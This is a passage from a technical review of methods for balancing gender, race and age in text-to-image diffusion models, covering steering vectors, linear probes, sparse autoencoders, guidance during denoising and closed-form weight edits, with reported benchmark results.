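On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this improved the average gender split from about 85/15 to 53/47. The deviation ratio for four racial groups, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means a single group, fell from 0.60 to 0.04. The pictures also stayed much closer to the originals than they did with the bottleneck vectors. With gender correction, the DINO similarity between corrected and original pictures was 0.92, compared with 0.62 for the vectors. On captions without people, the FID between the two sets of pictures was 0.23, compared with 15.78.

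Training without the markings lowered the similarity to 0.89 and left the balance about the same. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using attention to place the attribute, while the markings sharpen the boundary. A version for gender, race and age together made the model 9.4% larger and raised the time per picture from 3.69 to 3.98 seconds. The method needs new training for each set of attributes and works poorly when the original model draws faces unclearly.

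EFA has no equivalent of EquiSteer's gate. EFA's second training situation teaches the network to draw a woman even when the prompt says "male", so a user who asks for a male doctor could well get a woman. An operator would need a separate check for such prompts. EquiSteer's gate might work, but neither paper tests the combination.

### Scenes with several people

EquiSteer pushes everyone in a scene towards the same group, as a changed text embedding does. Its gate also switches the correction on or off for the whole image, so the word "male" in "a male doctor and a nurse" can switch it off for the nurse too. On prompts with two professions, EquiSteer reduced the gender gap by 83% on SDXL but only by 48% on SANA, from 0.295 to 0.155.

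Sambandham and Schön's method for steering each person separately, spatially gated steering (October 2026), shifts the text embedding rather than the activations, but uses the activations to find out where the people are. On FLUX.1-dev, with 21 denoising steps, it works as follows:

1. The first four steps run normally.
2. At the next step, a small network uses the self-attention between regions of the picture to output a mask Mᵢ for each person i.
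3. The program assigns each person one of eight combinations of gender and race at random.
4. For six steps, it runs the model once with the original embedding and once more per person, with that person's attribute vector added. It then combines the predicted velocities.
5. The remaining steps run normally.

The combination in step 4 is

v = v(original) + λ · Σ [v(person i) − v(original)] · Mᵢ

The method applies each difference only within that person's mask. Setting λ = 4 amplifies each difference, much as classifier-free guidance amplifies the effect of a prompt. A picture of three people takes nearly twice as long to generate because it requires 18 runs on top of the usual 21.

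The starting point is a compromise between picture quality and the time left for steering. Starting two steps earlier degraded the pictures because the network could not yet separate the people reliably. When steering started two steps later and stopped at the same point, it had too little time to work, and the share of people who appeared with their assigned race fell from 71% to 48%.

Diversity and racial balance improved on Stable Diffusion 3.5, as they had on FLUX.1-dev. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, diversity within pictures rose from 0.549 to 0.832 and racial skew fell from 0.615 to 0.306. Gender balance improved much less on FLUX.1-dev, from about an 80/20 split to 75/25. CEOs remained about 99% one gender, even though the program had assigned genders at even odds. Evidently, a vector that acts through the embedding can still fail to override a strong stereotype.

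Steering is less accurate when a picture contains more people. In a separate test on FLUX.1-dev, 84% of the people appeared with their assigned race in pictures of two, and 64% in pictures of four. Using masks made from the finished original pictures raised the 64% only to 70%, so most of the errors have a cause other than the masks.

In a blind comparison, 65 raters judged the steered pictures more diverse than the unmodified model's pictures in 88.5% of cases, counting ties as half. The two were roughly tied on overall preference, which suggests that the added diversity did not make the pictures noticeably worse.

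Sambandham and Schön suggest a program that reads the prompt and switches off steering for people whose gender or race is specified. Gaintseva and colleagues propose applying their gate separately to each person's region of the image, which could correct the nurse while leaving the male doctor unchanged, but they have not yet tested this.

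## Finding the layers and features that carry an attribute

A steering vector added throughout the network can change much more in a picture than the intended attribute. Zaleska and colleagues measured this on SDXL with the prompt "a photo of the USA president", which usually produces a picture of Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. They steered 100 pictures towards Obama and varied only which self-attention layers they applied the vector to.

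| Layers steered | Pictures of Obama | Similarity to the original pictures (CLIP-I) |
|---|---|---|
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |
| 20 chosen by their method | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 chosen at random | 51% | 0.932 |

Steering every layer succeeded most often but changed the pictures most. Steering random layers changed them least, probably because it often had no effect, and some of the 51% may have shown Obama anyway. Steering the 20 chosen layers succeeded eight percentage points less often than steering every layer, but kept the pictures much closer to the originals.

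The best place to intervene can also depend on the prompt. When Prakash and colleagues tried to add spectacles to characters in SDXL-Turbo, a change in the early part of the U-Net worked for Simba, but the change had to be in the late part for Jack Sparrow. This was a small demonstration, but it suggests that an operator should search for the right place instead of assuming one. Probes rank whole layers, while sparse autoencoders allow a finer search by splitting one layer's activations into separate features.

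### Ranking layers with probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about the finished picture from the activations at one layer. Zaleska and colleagues build their method, Implicit Choice-Modification (ICM), on such probes:

1. Generate about 3,000 pictures from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person". Record the activations at each layer and denoising step, and average them over all regions of the picture.
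2. Label the finished pictures with an image classifier such as CLIP.
3. For each layer and step, fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of, say, "woman" as 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Here h is the averaged activation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b.
4. Rank the layers by the accuracy of their probes, and keep the best two to four self-attention layers.
5. When generating new pictures, add α · w/‖w‖ to the activations of those layers from step 15 onwards.

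The last step uses the probe's weights w as a steering vector. For a given length, a change along w raises the probe's score the most. Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −2 and h = (0.2, 0.1). The score w·h + b is −1, so the probe gives a 27% probability of a woman. Moving h by 0.4 along w/‖w‖ = (0.6, 0.8) raises the score by 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the probability becomes 73%.

For gender on Stable Diffusion 1.5, ICM steers four layers, one in the middle block and three shortly after it, with α = 10 in one direction and −10 in the other. FD fell from 0.564 to 0.087, a split of about 56/44. For age, FD fell from 0.752 to 0.133, and for race from 0.558 to 0.266. The program draws one direction for a whole batch, so an operator who wants variety within a batch would have to draw one for each image.

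Fitting all the probes takes about 14 minutes on a 288-core processor. Averaging over regions makes this practical because it reduces the activations of a single layer from about 183 GB to 0.2 GB. A simpler version with one steering vector, calculated from five steps, balanced gender just as well.

Because the network represents stated and unstated genders somewhat differently, Zaleska and colleagues compared probes trained on neutral prompts with probes trained on explicit ones, using the same layers and strength. Balance was almost identical (FD of 0.089 for neutral prompts and 0.087 for explicit ones), but the neutral version kept the pictures closer to the originals (CLIP-I of 0.883 against 0.850). The paper's main gender result matches the explicit version, so it understates how well the neutral version preserves pictures. But neutral prompts produced so few old people that the researchers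 had to add hints such as "a person with gray hair".

### Self-attention or cross-attention

The probes predicted an unstated gender more accurately from activations after self-attention than after cross-attention. Zaleska and colleagues then steered the same blocks of the network at each place. The table gives FD.

| Attribute | No correction | Steering after cross-attention | Steering after self-attention |
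|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 |

How cross-attention works helps explain the gap. All images generated from one neutral prompt receive the same value vectors, so a cross-attention layer's output can differ between images only in how it mixes those vectors. That leaves little room for information about a gender the prompt doesn't mention. Self-attention takes its values from the image itself, and Zaleska and colleagues suggest that it can therefore combine cues such as a hairstyle and lipstick into one gender.

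EquiSteer balances gender well by steering only cross-attention. This need not contradict the previous finding, because a gender signal can work well when inserted in one part of the network even if the network normally determines gender in another. When a prompt states a gender, that information enters the network through cross-attention. Gaintseva and colleagues imitate this signal at every cross-attention layer and step, so the rest of the network responds much as if the user had typed "female".

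The comparison in the table probably also puts cross-attention at a disadvantage. It tests steering in only a few blocks, starting at step 15, whereas earlier research that Zaleska and colleagues cite found that the text has most of its influence in the first steps. The figures are good evidence against steering cross-attention late and in few places, but they provide little evidence about EquiSteer's approach.

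Self-attention is also not consistently better when selected layers are fine-tuned instead of steered. It did better on gender (0.463 against 0.535) but worse on age (0.770 against 0.681) and race (0.524 against 0.449).

### What a probe can and cannot establish

An accurate probe shows that a layer's activations contain information about gender, but not that later layers use it. The information might be a by-product with no effect on the picture. The only way to test this is to change the activations and see whether the picture changes. The steering results above are therefore stronger evidence that the model uses this information than the probe accuracies that led to them.

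Low probe accuracy is also ambiguous, because a linear classifier may miss information that a more complex one could extract. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. At step 6 of 28, it could often describe details that the prompt didn't specify and that were still blurred or invisible in the picture. Its accuracy was low when they gave it activations from the wrong picture, so it was not just guessing from the question. Layout and lighting were readable early, while answers about clothing and hair, which often signal gender, improved a lot in later steps.

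Yamamoto and colleagues also estimated how much each component of the network contributes to an attribute, and confirmed that intervening on the top-ranked components changes that attribute. The ranking varied considerably between attributes, so an operator should repeat the search for each one. However, ICM's layers for gender and age on Stable Diffusion 1.5 overlap in three places.

An attribute may also become fixed at a different step from the one where a probe can read it. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, measured directly when attributes become fixed in a model that draws tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. He paused each picture at 12 noise levels, restarted generation 12 times from each, and counted how often the outcome stayed the same. Whether the picture showed an animal or a vehicle became fixed at about twice the noise level at which it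 became fixed which animal it showed. A classifier-based measurement that needs less computation got the order of such choices mostly right, but not their timing. In ICM, steering from step 15 still changes the gender, so gender is not yet fixed when the probes can read it.

### Splitting activations into features with DiffLens

A single number in a layer's activations may respond to several unrelated properties, so changing it to adjust gender can change the others too. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single visual property.

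*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* applies this idea to the U-Net bottleneck, in a method called DiffLens. Its autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder:

s = TopK(W₁(h − b))

ĥ = W₂s + b

Here h is the bottleneck activation, s is the list of features, and ĥ is the reconstruction. TopK keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector b to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖². For Stable Diffusion, the researchers trained one autoencoder with 5,120 features for all denoising steps, using 100,000 generated face pictures.

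The next task is to find the features connected with gender. A small classifier F estimates from the features how likely the picture is to show, say, a woman. The attribution score of feature i is

Aᵢ = (sᵢ − sᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + a(s − s′))/∂sᵢ da

where s′ is a baseline, for example all zeros. The formula moves the features gradually from the baseline to their actual values and adds up the effect of feature i on F along the way. Suppose F = 0.1 + 0.2s₁ + 0.05s₂, the baseline is zero and the features are (3, 2). The scores are 0.6 and 0.1, which together account for the rise in F from 0.1 to 0.8. DiffLens adds up the scores over 1,000 pictures and keeps the features with the highest totals, 30 in the main tests.

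These scores have the same limitation as a probe, because they measure a feature's effect on the classifier, not on the finished picture. The test comes when DiffLens multiplies the chosen features by a factor β and puts the change back into the network:

h(new) = h + W₂(s(new) − s)

Only the change passes through the decoder, so anything the autoencoder reconstructs badly, such as some backgrounds in Stable Diffusion, stays as it was. For each batch, the program picks a group at random and multiplies its features by 1.4 to 1.5 for gender, 3 for old people and 5 for Black people. Multiplication has no effect on a feature that is at zero. The paper also describes adding a constant, which avoids this limit, but its experiments use multiplication.

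An ablation on P2, a face generator that takes no prompt, separates the contributions of the autoencoder and the attribution scores. All the figures are for gender.

| What the program changes | FD | FID | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.226 | 33.38 | – |
| The most active original neurons | 0.190 | 34.27 | 0.806 |
| The most active autoencoder features | 0.303 | 32.70 | 0.939 |
| Original neurons with the highest attribution | 0.072 | 41.68 | 0.860 |
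| Autoencoder features with the highest attribution (DiffLens) | 0.002 | 31.93 | 0.948 |

Choosing by attribution balances the genders, and working with autoencoder features preserves the pictures. Choosing the most active autoencoder features made the skew worse, so strong activity is a poor guide. The exact FD of 0.002 deserves little weight, because even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.006 on average with the 10,000 pictures used here. For the same reason, the results for k = 32, 64 and 128 (0.002, 0.005 and 0.008) don't show that a smaller k is better.

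On Stable Diffusion, FD fell from 0.564 to 0.046 for gender and from 0.752 to 0.049 for age, but only from 0.558 to 0.401 for race. The paper suggests that racial features are harder to identify, that unbalanced training data may make learning unstable, and that race is hard to evaluate.

To see what else changes along with gender, the researchers reversed P2's ratio of men to women from 3:7 to 7:3. In the pictures they selected, smiles, glasses and backgrounds mostly stayed the same, while two earlier methods that steer the bottleneck distorted faces or altered apparent race. These results are examples rather than counts, though the high CLIP-I in the ablation is consistent with them.

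The features chosen for gender do not isolate it. They include short hair, moustaches, a lowered head and a face turned to the side, and the turned face is also linked to age because it often appears in pictures of older men. Strengthening such features may produce more men partly by producing more stereotypical portraits of men. Steering towards Black faces often produced short hair too. An operator can leave out individual features, and the paper shows examples that control gender separately from pose, hair length and smile.

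### Sparse features in the text encoder

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, use the same tool on the text encoder. Their method, SAE Debias, trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for 257,478 short biographies, labelled with 28 occupations and two genders. For each occupation, the program subtracts the average features of the women's biographies from those of the men's, which gives a direction Δ. It then changes the vector z of the word for the job in the prompt:

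z(new) = z + W₂(γΔ)

where γ is a small negative number. For an occupation outside the 28, the program uses a weighted average of the stored directions, with more weight on those most similar to the new word's features.

SAE Debias adds a fixed vector for each known occupation, whereas DiffLens rescales the features active in the current input. If the autoencoder reconstructs its input well, W₂Δ is close to the difference between the average text vectors for men and women, so the result should resemble embedding arithmetic with a separate direction for each job. The formula always moves the text vector from male towards female, so it should reduce the skew for plumbers but worsen it for nurses.

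The measured effect is small. Skew here means the average share of the more common gender across 83 professions, with ten pictures each. A balanced generator would score about 62%. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, skew fell from 85.18% to 83.49%, a difference of about 14 pictures out of 830, which could be due to chance. On SDXL, skew fell by more than 6%, but the Inception Score, which is higher when pictures are varied and easy for an image classifier to recognise, also fell, from 13.79 to 10.25. Wu and colleagues describe image quality as largely unaffected, which fits the three older models but not SDXL.

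### What carries over to transformer generators

Newer generators lack the U-Net bottleneck that DiffLens changes, and many also lack separate cross-attention layers, but probes require neither. On FLUX, Zaleska and colleagues steered ten layers chosen by ICM. Steering towards women raised their share from 61% to 98%, and steering towards men raised theirs from 39% to 95%. The method therefore gave strong control over gender, though they did not report a test of balance across occupations on this model.

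Sparse autoencoders can also work on transformer layers. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained 150 of them on two transformer generators and searched for features that match a text such as "red dress". Steering a single feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement from a reference method that had access to activations from a picture of the target. But an autoencoder could reconstruct activations accurately while leaving many of its features unused, so low reconstruction error does not guarantee a useful feature for every attribute. In one example, doubling the steering strength did not bring the picture closer to the target and nearly doubled the changes elsewhere in it. The benchmark covers properties such as colour and material, and does not test demographic attributes.

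Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, designed a search specifically for demographic bias in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They take two prompts that name the same occupation but different genders or races, and generate a picture from each with the same initial noise. They then repeat the first generation, but replace the image activations at one layer with those from the second. The replacement covers the noisiest 30% of the process. The layer's score is

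C = 1 − LPIPS(patched picture, second picture)

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, so a high score means replacing this one layer moved the first picture close to the second. The best layers were 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev, and 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3, where the peaks were less distinct.

This search avoids the main weakness of probes because it intervenes on the network, but it has two weaknesses of its own. LPIPS compares whole images, so a layer that controls pose or background can also score well. Both prompts also state the attribute, and Zaleska and colleagues warn that such prompts may not show how the network fills in an attribute that the prompt leaves out.

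Chen and colleagues also examined where attention goes in the selected layers. In the early layers, attention spreads over the whole picture and seems to set up its layout. Image regions take in the most information from the word that names the attribute in layer 18 of FLUX.1-dev and layer 3 of Stable Diffusion 3. In the late layers, attention between image regions spreads out again, which would distribute the attribute across the picture. The researchers inferred these roles from attention patterns and did not test each one with its own intervention.

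In these generators, text and image vectors update each other, so bias can also pass from the image vectors back to the text vectors. When Stable Diffusion 3 processed a neutral prompt, its text vectors soon moved closer to those for the stereotyped version of the prompt than to those for the opposite version. Steering only the image vectors reversed this movement, which is good evidence that the image vectors influence the text vectors. This influence may explain why correcting the embedding once at the start can fail.

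For the correction itself, FairFlow learns one vector per selected layer and group. Training minimises

L = L(layers) + 0.2 · L(output) + 0.01 · L(size)

The first term is the squared distance between the steered activations and those from the prompt that names the target group. The second is the same distance for the model's predicted velocity, and the third penalises long vectors, which tend to pick up irrelevant differences in background or lighting. The program adds the vectors to the image activations during the same early part of generation, then restores the activations to their original length. Steering added 0.056 seconds per picture on Stable Diffusion 3.

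An ablation on that model tests how much the choice of layers matters. It uses the same fairness score as the FairImagen tests, where 1 means equal shares.

| Version | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Plain difference between activations, no training | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.134 |
| Learned vectors, lowest-scoring layers | 0.303 | 0.290 | 0.310 |
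| Learned vectors, random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
| Learned vectors, selected layers (FairFlow) | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

The selected layers did best, but randomly chosen layers achieved about two thirds of the improvement for gender and race, with slightly better image quality and prompt match. Training the vectors mattered more than choosing the layers, since the untrained difference had almost no effect. The gender result is also closer to balance than it looks, because even a perfectly balanced generator would average about 0.69 with only six pictures per prompt.

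Stronger steering raised the gender score slightly, to 0.621, but lowered the combined score to 0.336 and visibly damaged the pictures. Even in well-chosen layers, an operator has to tune the strength separately for each attribute.

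## Correcting the image during denoising

A steering vector stays the same for every picture, even though one picture may already show a woman and another may need a large change. Guidance instead computes a new correction from the image in progress at each denoising step. In general,

ε(corrected) = ε(prompt, zₜ, t) + s · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇L(zₜ)

The loss L measures how far the attribute estimated from the latent zₜ is from its target. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and s scales it. Because the sampler subtracts the predicted noise, adding the scaled gradient to the prediction moves the latent towards a lower loss.

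Classifier guidance is the simplest case. A classifier estimates the probability f that the picture shows a woman, and L = −log f. If the classifier is a logistic regression with weights v, the push on the latent is proportional to (1 − f)v. The factor 1 − f is 0.9 when f is 0.1 and 0.1 when f is 0.9, so the correction weakens as the picture approaches the target. With a more complex classifier, the direction of the push also differs between pictures.

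Ordinary image classifiers fail on latents that are mostly noise. One remedy is to estimate the finished picture from the current latent and classify the estimate, but early in denoising the estimate is a blurry average of many possible pictures. Another is to predict the attribute from the denoising network's activations. d'Audiffret and colleagues compared the two methods on a small face generator, with eyeglasses as the attribute. At the strongest setting, using activations lowered FD from 0.614 to 0.156, while classifying the estimated picture lowered it to 0.489.

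### Balancing a whole batch

Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, introduced a form of guidance that controls the shares in a batch instead of the attribute of each picture. At every denoising step, the program does the following:

1. It runs the first half of the U-Net on all the pictures and collects their bottleneck activations h.
2. A linear classifier estimates each picture's group probabilities from h. The program averages them to get the batch's estimated shares.
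3. It calculates the chi-squared distance L between these shares and the target.
4. It replaces h with h − γ∇L, where γ is the strength, and runs the second half of the U-Net to get the corrected noise prediction.

Training the classifier for one attribute took about eight minutes with 2,000 labelled photographs of faces. That classifier did not work on Stable Diffusion, so the researchers trained another on 10,000 generated pictures of men and women.

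The alternative is to assign each picture a gender in advance. This can force a change on a picture that already has a clearly male or female face, and such pictures often came out distorted. Batch guidance mostly changes pictures whose gender is still unclear. If a picture has probability p of showing a woman, the push on its classifier score is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.01. If the picture is instead assigned "woman" in advance, the push is 1 − p, so it is strongest for the most clearly male faces.

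On a face generator that takes no prompt, batch guidance lowered FD for gender from 0.178 to 0.049, while assigning genders in advance lowered it to 0.113. The two methods performed almost equally on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where batch guidance lowered FD for doctors from 0.355 to 0.015 and assigning genders lowered it to 0.021. Batch guidance did worse in a later test that also included nurses and receptionists. According to figures collected by d'Audiffret and colleagues, FD for gender fell from 0.564 to 0.222, but FD for race barely changed, from 0.558 to 0.544.

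Batch guidance doesn't work when a user requests one picture. The estimated share of women is then the classifier's probability for that picture, and an equal target pulls it towards 0.5, making the face ambiguous. Larger batches work better. In the face test, FD fell from 0.108 with batches of two to 0.062 with ten and 0.046 with a hundred. A service could pool single-picture requests for the same prompt, or choose a demographic group at random for each picture and accept more distortion.

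Keeping a record of earlier pictures might also help. *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (Luan, Ng and Ling, 2026) describes two methods from 2025, both called FairGen. The one by Jiang and colleagues trains a separate adapter for each attribute, while the other trains a guidance module and adds a memory module. If the memory module counts the groups already drawn, it could balance a long series of single requests.

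### Fair Diffusion: an edit direction chosen at random

Fair Diffusion, which other papers also class as prompting or fine-tuning, dates from 2023. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, present the journal version. A lookup table lists the prompts that need correction, such as those that mention firefighters. For each picture, the program decides at random whether to promote "female person" and suppress "male person", or the reverse. It then extends classifier-free guidance by one term:

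ε(fair) = ε(empty) + w · [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)] + γ

Here γ is the edit. If the draw favours women, γ starts as a multiple of ε("female person") − ε("male person"). A threshold then keeps only the largest values so that most of the picture stays the same. By Bayes' rule, ε("female person") − ε(empty) indicates how to change the latent to make "female person" a more likely description of it. The generator's own noise predictions therefore supply the gradient, and the method needs no separate classifier.

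Fair Diffusion picks a direction at random for each image, so it also works when a user requests only one. An operator can set any target proportions by changing the probability of each direction.

The journal version begins with an audit of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Friedrich and colleagues compared 1.83 million training pictures that matched about 150 occupations with 250 generated pictures per occupation. The generator amplified the gender skew in 56% of occupations, reduced it in 22% and kept it within four percentage points of the training data in the other 22%. The comparison does not account for whether the training captions state a gender, so it may overstate amplification in the way that Seshadri, Singh and Elazar describe.

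The audit also tested CLIP's image vectors. Pictures of men were closer to pictures of science and engineering, and pictures of women were closer to pictures of the arts and caregiving. For science and the arts, the effect size was 0.63 when the audit compared men with women, and more than twice that, 1.48, when it compared white men with Black women.

With Fair Diffusion, the median share of women came within four percentage points of 50%, both for occupations that had leaned male and for those that had leaned female. Some occupations still fell outside that range, but with 250 pictures per occupation, even a perfectly balanced generator would do so nearly one time in five. "Dishwasher" was an outlier because the word also names a machine.

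Parihar and colleagues got mixed results with the method. FD fell from 0.355 to 0.035 for doctors, but only from 0.317 to 0.227 in a test without a profession. Because the method depends on a lookup table and several strength settings, its results may vary a lot with the setup.

### Optimizing the text embedding with CLIP

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) introduces Text Embedding Steering (TES), which uses the image in progress to correct the text embedding. TES first generates a rough preview for each random seed, ranks the previews with CLIP, and assigns half the seeds to each gender. It then adds a small change, Δe, to the embedding and revises Δe repeatedly during denoising.

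An initial update comes early in denoising. Then, from about 10% to 50% of the way through, the program estimates the finished picture at each step, decodes it and calculates

L = a · L(attribute) + b · [1 − CLIP similarity to the prompt] + c · ‖Δe‖²

The attribute loss is low when CLIP matches the picture more closely to the assigned description, "a male person" or "a female person", than to the other. The second term preserves the profession, and the third keeps the embedding close to the original. The program changes Δe in the direction that lowers L and uses the new embedding at the next step.

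In tests of six professions on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a score for how unevenly the images were split between groups (0 is an even split) fell from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. Most of the improvement came from the repeated later revisions. In an ablation on gender, the score was 0.82 without correction, 0.81 with only the initial update, 0.29 with only the later revisions and 0.25 with both.

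The effect on image quality is less certain. In the main gender test, FID improved from 259 to 226, but with a different prompt wording it worsened from 275 to 304. The second comparison may mix two generators, because its figures for the unmodified model are identical to those the paper gives for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Repeating the whole generation

Luan and colleagues avoid blurry estimates by classifying finished pictures. They treat denoising as a control problem, in which a correction uₜ at each step changes the path of each latent. The goal is to minimise

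D(estimated shares ‖ target shares) + (ρ/2) · (sum of all squared corrections)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are equal. The second term discourages large changes to the pictures. The program starts with corrections of zero and generates a complete batch. It classifies the results, traces the gradient back through every denoising step, and updates all the corrections. It then generates the batch again from the same initial noise, usually about ten times.

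The researchers tested this on face generators that take no prompt, so the results don't show how well it would work for a prompt like "a CEO". On a diffusion model, FD fell from 0.25 to 0.028 for age, from 0.052 to 0.009 for gender and from 0.65 to 0.038 for race, with slightly better FID in each case. Choosing gender independently at even odds for each of 960 pictures would give an FD of about 0.018. The method's gender result is lower because it balances each batch. For the 24 combinations of age, gender and race, FD fell from 0.308 to 0.061.

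### Guidance from a sentence instead of labels

Debias Anything, the method of d'Audiffret and colleagues, needs no images labelled by gender or race. It uses SigLIP 2, which, like CLIP, maps images and text into one vector space. A small adapter network learns to predict the finished image's SigLIP 2 vector from the generator's activations. Each generator needs only one adapter for all attributes.

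To balance gender, an operator writes "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". Subtracting the second sentence's vector from the first's gives a direction, and each picture's score is the dot product of its predicted vector with that direction. The program then assigns each picture a gender, meeting the target numbers while changing the pictures as little as possible. Suppose four pictures score −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, where positive means closer to "woman". With a target of two women, the program pushes the last two towards "woman" and the others towards "man", so only the third has to switch. It repeats the assignment at every denoising step.

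On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FD fell from 0.564 to 0.200 for gender, from 0.752 to 0.206 for age and from 0.558 to 0.195 for race. The gender figure is an average, and results differed widely between occupations. After correction, women made up 51% of doctors but still 71% of nurses and 77% of receptionists.

The paper's explanation is that guidance can only favour pictures the model already produces, and few of those show male nurses. But male nurses are rare only under the neutral prompt, which guidance does not change. If that prompt gives 99.5% women, guidance has to multiply the odds of a man by 199 to reach an even split. EquiSteer, which adds a gender signal directly, came much closer to an even split for nurses on the same generator.

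Strong guidance also makes pictures more alike. In one set of examples, faces that had been turned away all ended up facing the camera. The researchers therefore add a diversity term. To compute it, they add noise to the estimated picture, denoise it again and measure how much the picture's predicted vector changes. The vector changes little for typical pictures, so rewarding a large change favours unusual ones. On the small face generator, this term also lowered FD for gender from 0.031 to 0.006.

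### Time and memory

The measured costs come from different hardware and picture sizes, so they indicate only rough magnitudes.

| Method | Preparation | Cost during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | A classifier for each attribute | About seven times faster than guidance through an image classifier |
| Fair Diffusion | A lookup table | Four network runs per step instead of two, for two attribute phrases |
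| TES | None | 37.3 seconds per picture instead of 3.2; 9.9 GB of memory instead of 3.6 GB |
| Distribution alignment (Luan and colleagues) | An image classifier | 0.26 seconds per picture and 3.9 GB per batch, for 32 tiny pictures |
| Debias Anything | 6 hours to generate training pictures and 11 hours to train the adapter | About 1.1 seconds per picture, in batches of 100 |

The figure for distribution alignment looks low only because the pictures were 32 × 32 pixels and were generated on a fast H200 processor. A backward pass takes two to three times as much computation as a forward pass, so repeating both ten times takes 30 to 40 times the computation of ordinary generation. Larger batches take somewhat less time per picture but need more memory. A batch of 256 pictures took 0.20 seconds per picture and used 29.5 GB.

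### How classifier errors reach the picture

Guidance moves pictures towards the target as measured by the classifier, so the classifier's errors can skew the result. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of women correctly but only 85% of men. If the true share of women is p, the measured share is 0.95p + 0.15(1 − p). When guidance brings the measured share to 50%, only about 44% of the pictures show women.

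Evaluating pictures with the same classifier that guided them would hide this error. Luan and colleagues calculate FD this way, so their very low values are probably too favourable. Parihar and colleagues use separate classifiers for guidance and evaluation. Kim, Kim and Baik guide with CLIP and count groups with FairFace, but they also measure quality by CLIP's match between picture and prompt, which their method optimises directly.

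Averaging probabilities instead of counting labels causes another problem. Ten ambiguous faces, each with a 50% probability of being female, count as a balanced batch. Both the loss and the FD in *Balancing Act* use such averages. This may explain why the paper reports an FD of 0.251 for eyeglasses before correction, which would mean that about a third of the faces wore them, although only 5% of the training faces do. When d'Audiffret and colleagues counted labels on the same generator, they got an FD of 0.666, or about 3% with eyeglasses.

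Guidance can also get the desired output from a classifier without producing the intended attribute. An early version of Debias Anything that read only the middle block of Stable Diffusion tended to render eyeglasses as a bright mask on the lower face. Even when the intended attribute appears correctly, other attributes may change with it. On the small face generator, strong guidance towards eyeglasses changed the gender split from about 57/43 to 74/26.

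The guide and the evaluation sometimes define a group differently. Debias Anything steers towards "a young person", which probably means someone in their twenties, but the evaluation counts only people under 20 as young. d'Audiffret and colleagues propose correcting for known classifier errors during generation, so that guidance targets the true shares. This would fix errors in the count, but not the painted mask.

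## Editing the weights directly

A closed-form edit uses a formula to change a few weight matrices once. The generator then runs at its usual speed without any extra code, whereas guidance has to compute a correction for every picture. The edited matrices, Wₖ and Wᵥ, compute the keys and values in the cross-attention layers. Their only input is the text embedding, so a program can calculate in advance what each matrix outputs for the "doctor" vector and what it should output instead.

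The edit can't pick a gender at random for each image, so it has to move the output for "doctor" to a point where the initial noise leads to men about as often as women. Each edit is an exact calculation, but finding this point takes trial and error.

### TIME: moving one prompt towards another

Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) introduced TIME in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The operator supplies a source prompt that leaves an attribute unspecified, such as "a CEO", and a destination prompt that specifies it, such as "a female CEO". TIME pairs the vector for each word in the source with the vector for the same word in the destination. It drops the vector for "female", but the text encoder has already mixed some of that word's meaning into the vector for "CEO".

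Let cᵢ be the source vectors, cᵢ* the matching destination vectors and W the old matrix, which can be Wₖ or Wᵥ. The desired outputs are vᵢ* = Wcᵢ*. TIME looks for the new matrix W′ that minimises

Σ ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The first term moves the outputs for "a CEO" towards those for "a female CEO". The second penalises any change to the matrix, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Both terms are sums of squares, so setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution:

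W′ = (λW + Σ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ)(λI + Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

For a single source vector of length one, the new output lies a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the way from the old output to the desired one, so a small λ gives a strong edit. To correct gender skew, Orgad and colleagues edit each profession partway toward its less stereotypical gender. They search for a separate λ for each profession, so that a prompt such as "A photo of a CEO" produces about as many women as men. One edit changes 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters and takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

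They tested 35 professions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with wordings the search had not used, such as "A CEO laughing". Editing one profession at a time lowered the average relative deviation from 0.57 to 0.28, where 0 means equal shares. The share of women rose from 4% to 35% among CEOs and from 2% to 50% among farmers. The edit overshot for teachers, lowering the share of women from 85% to 35%.

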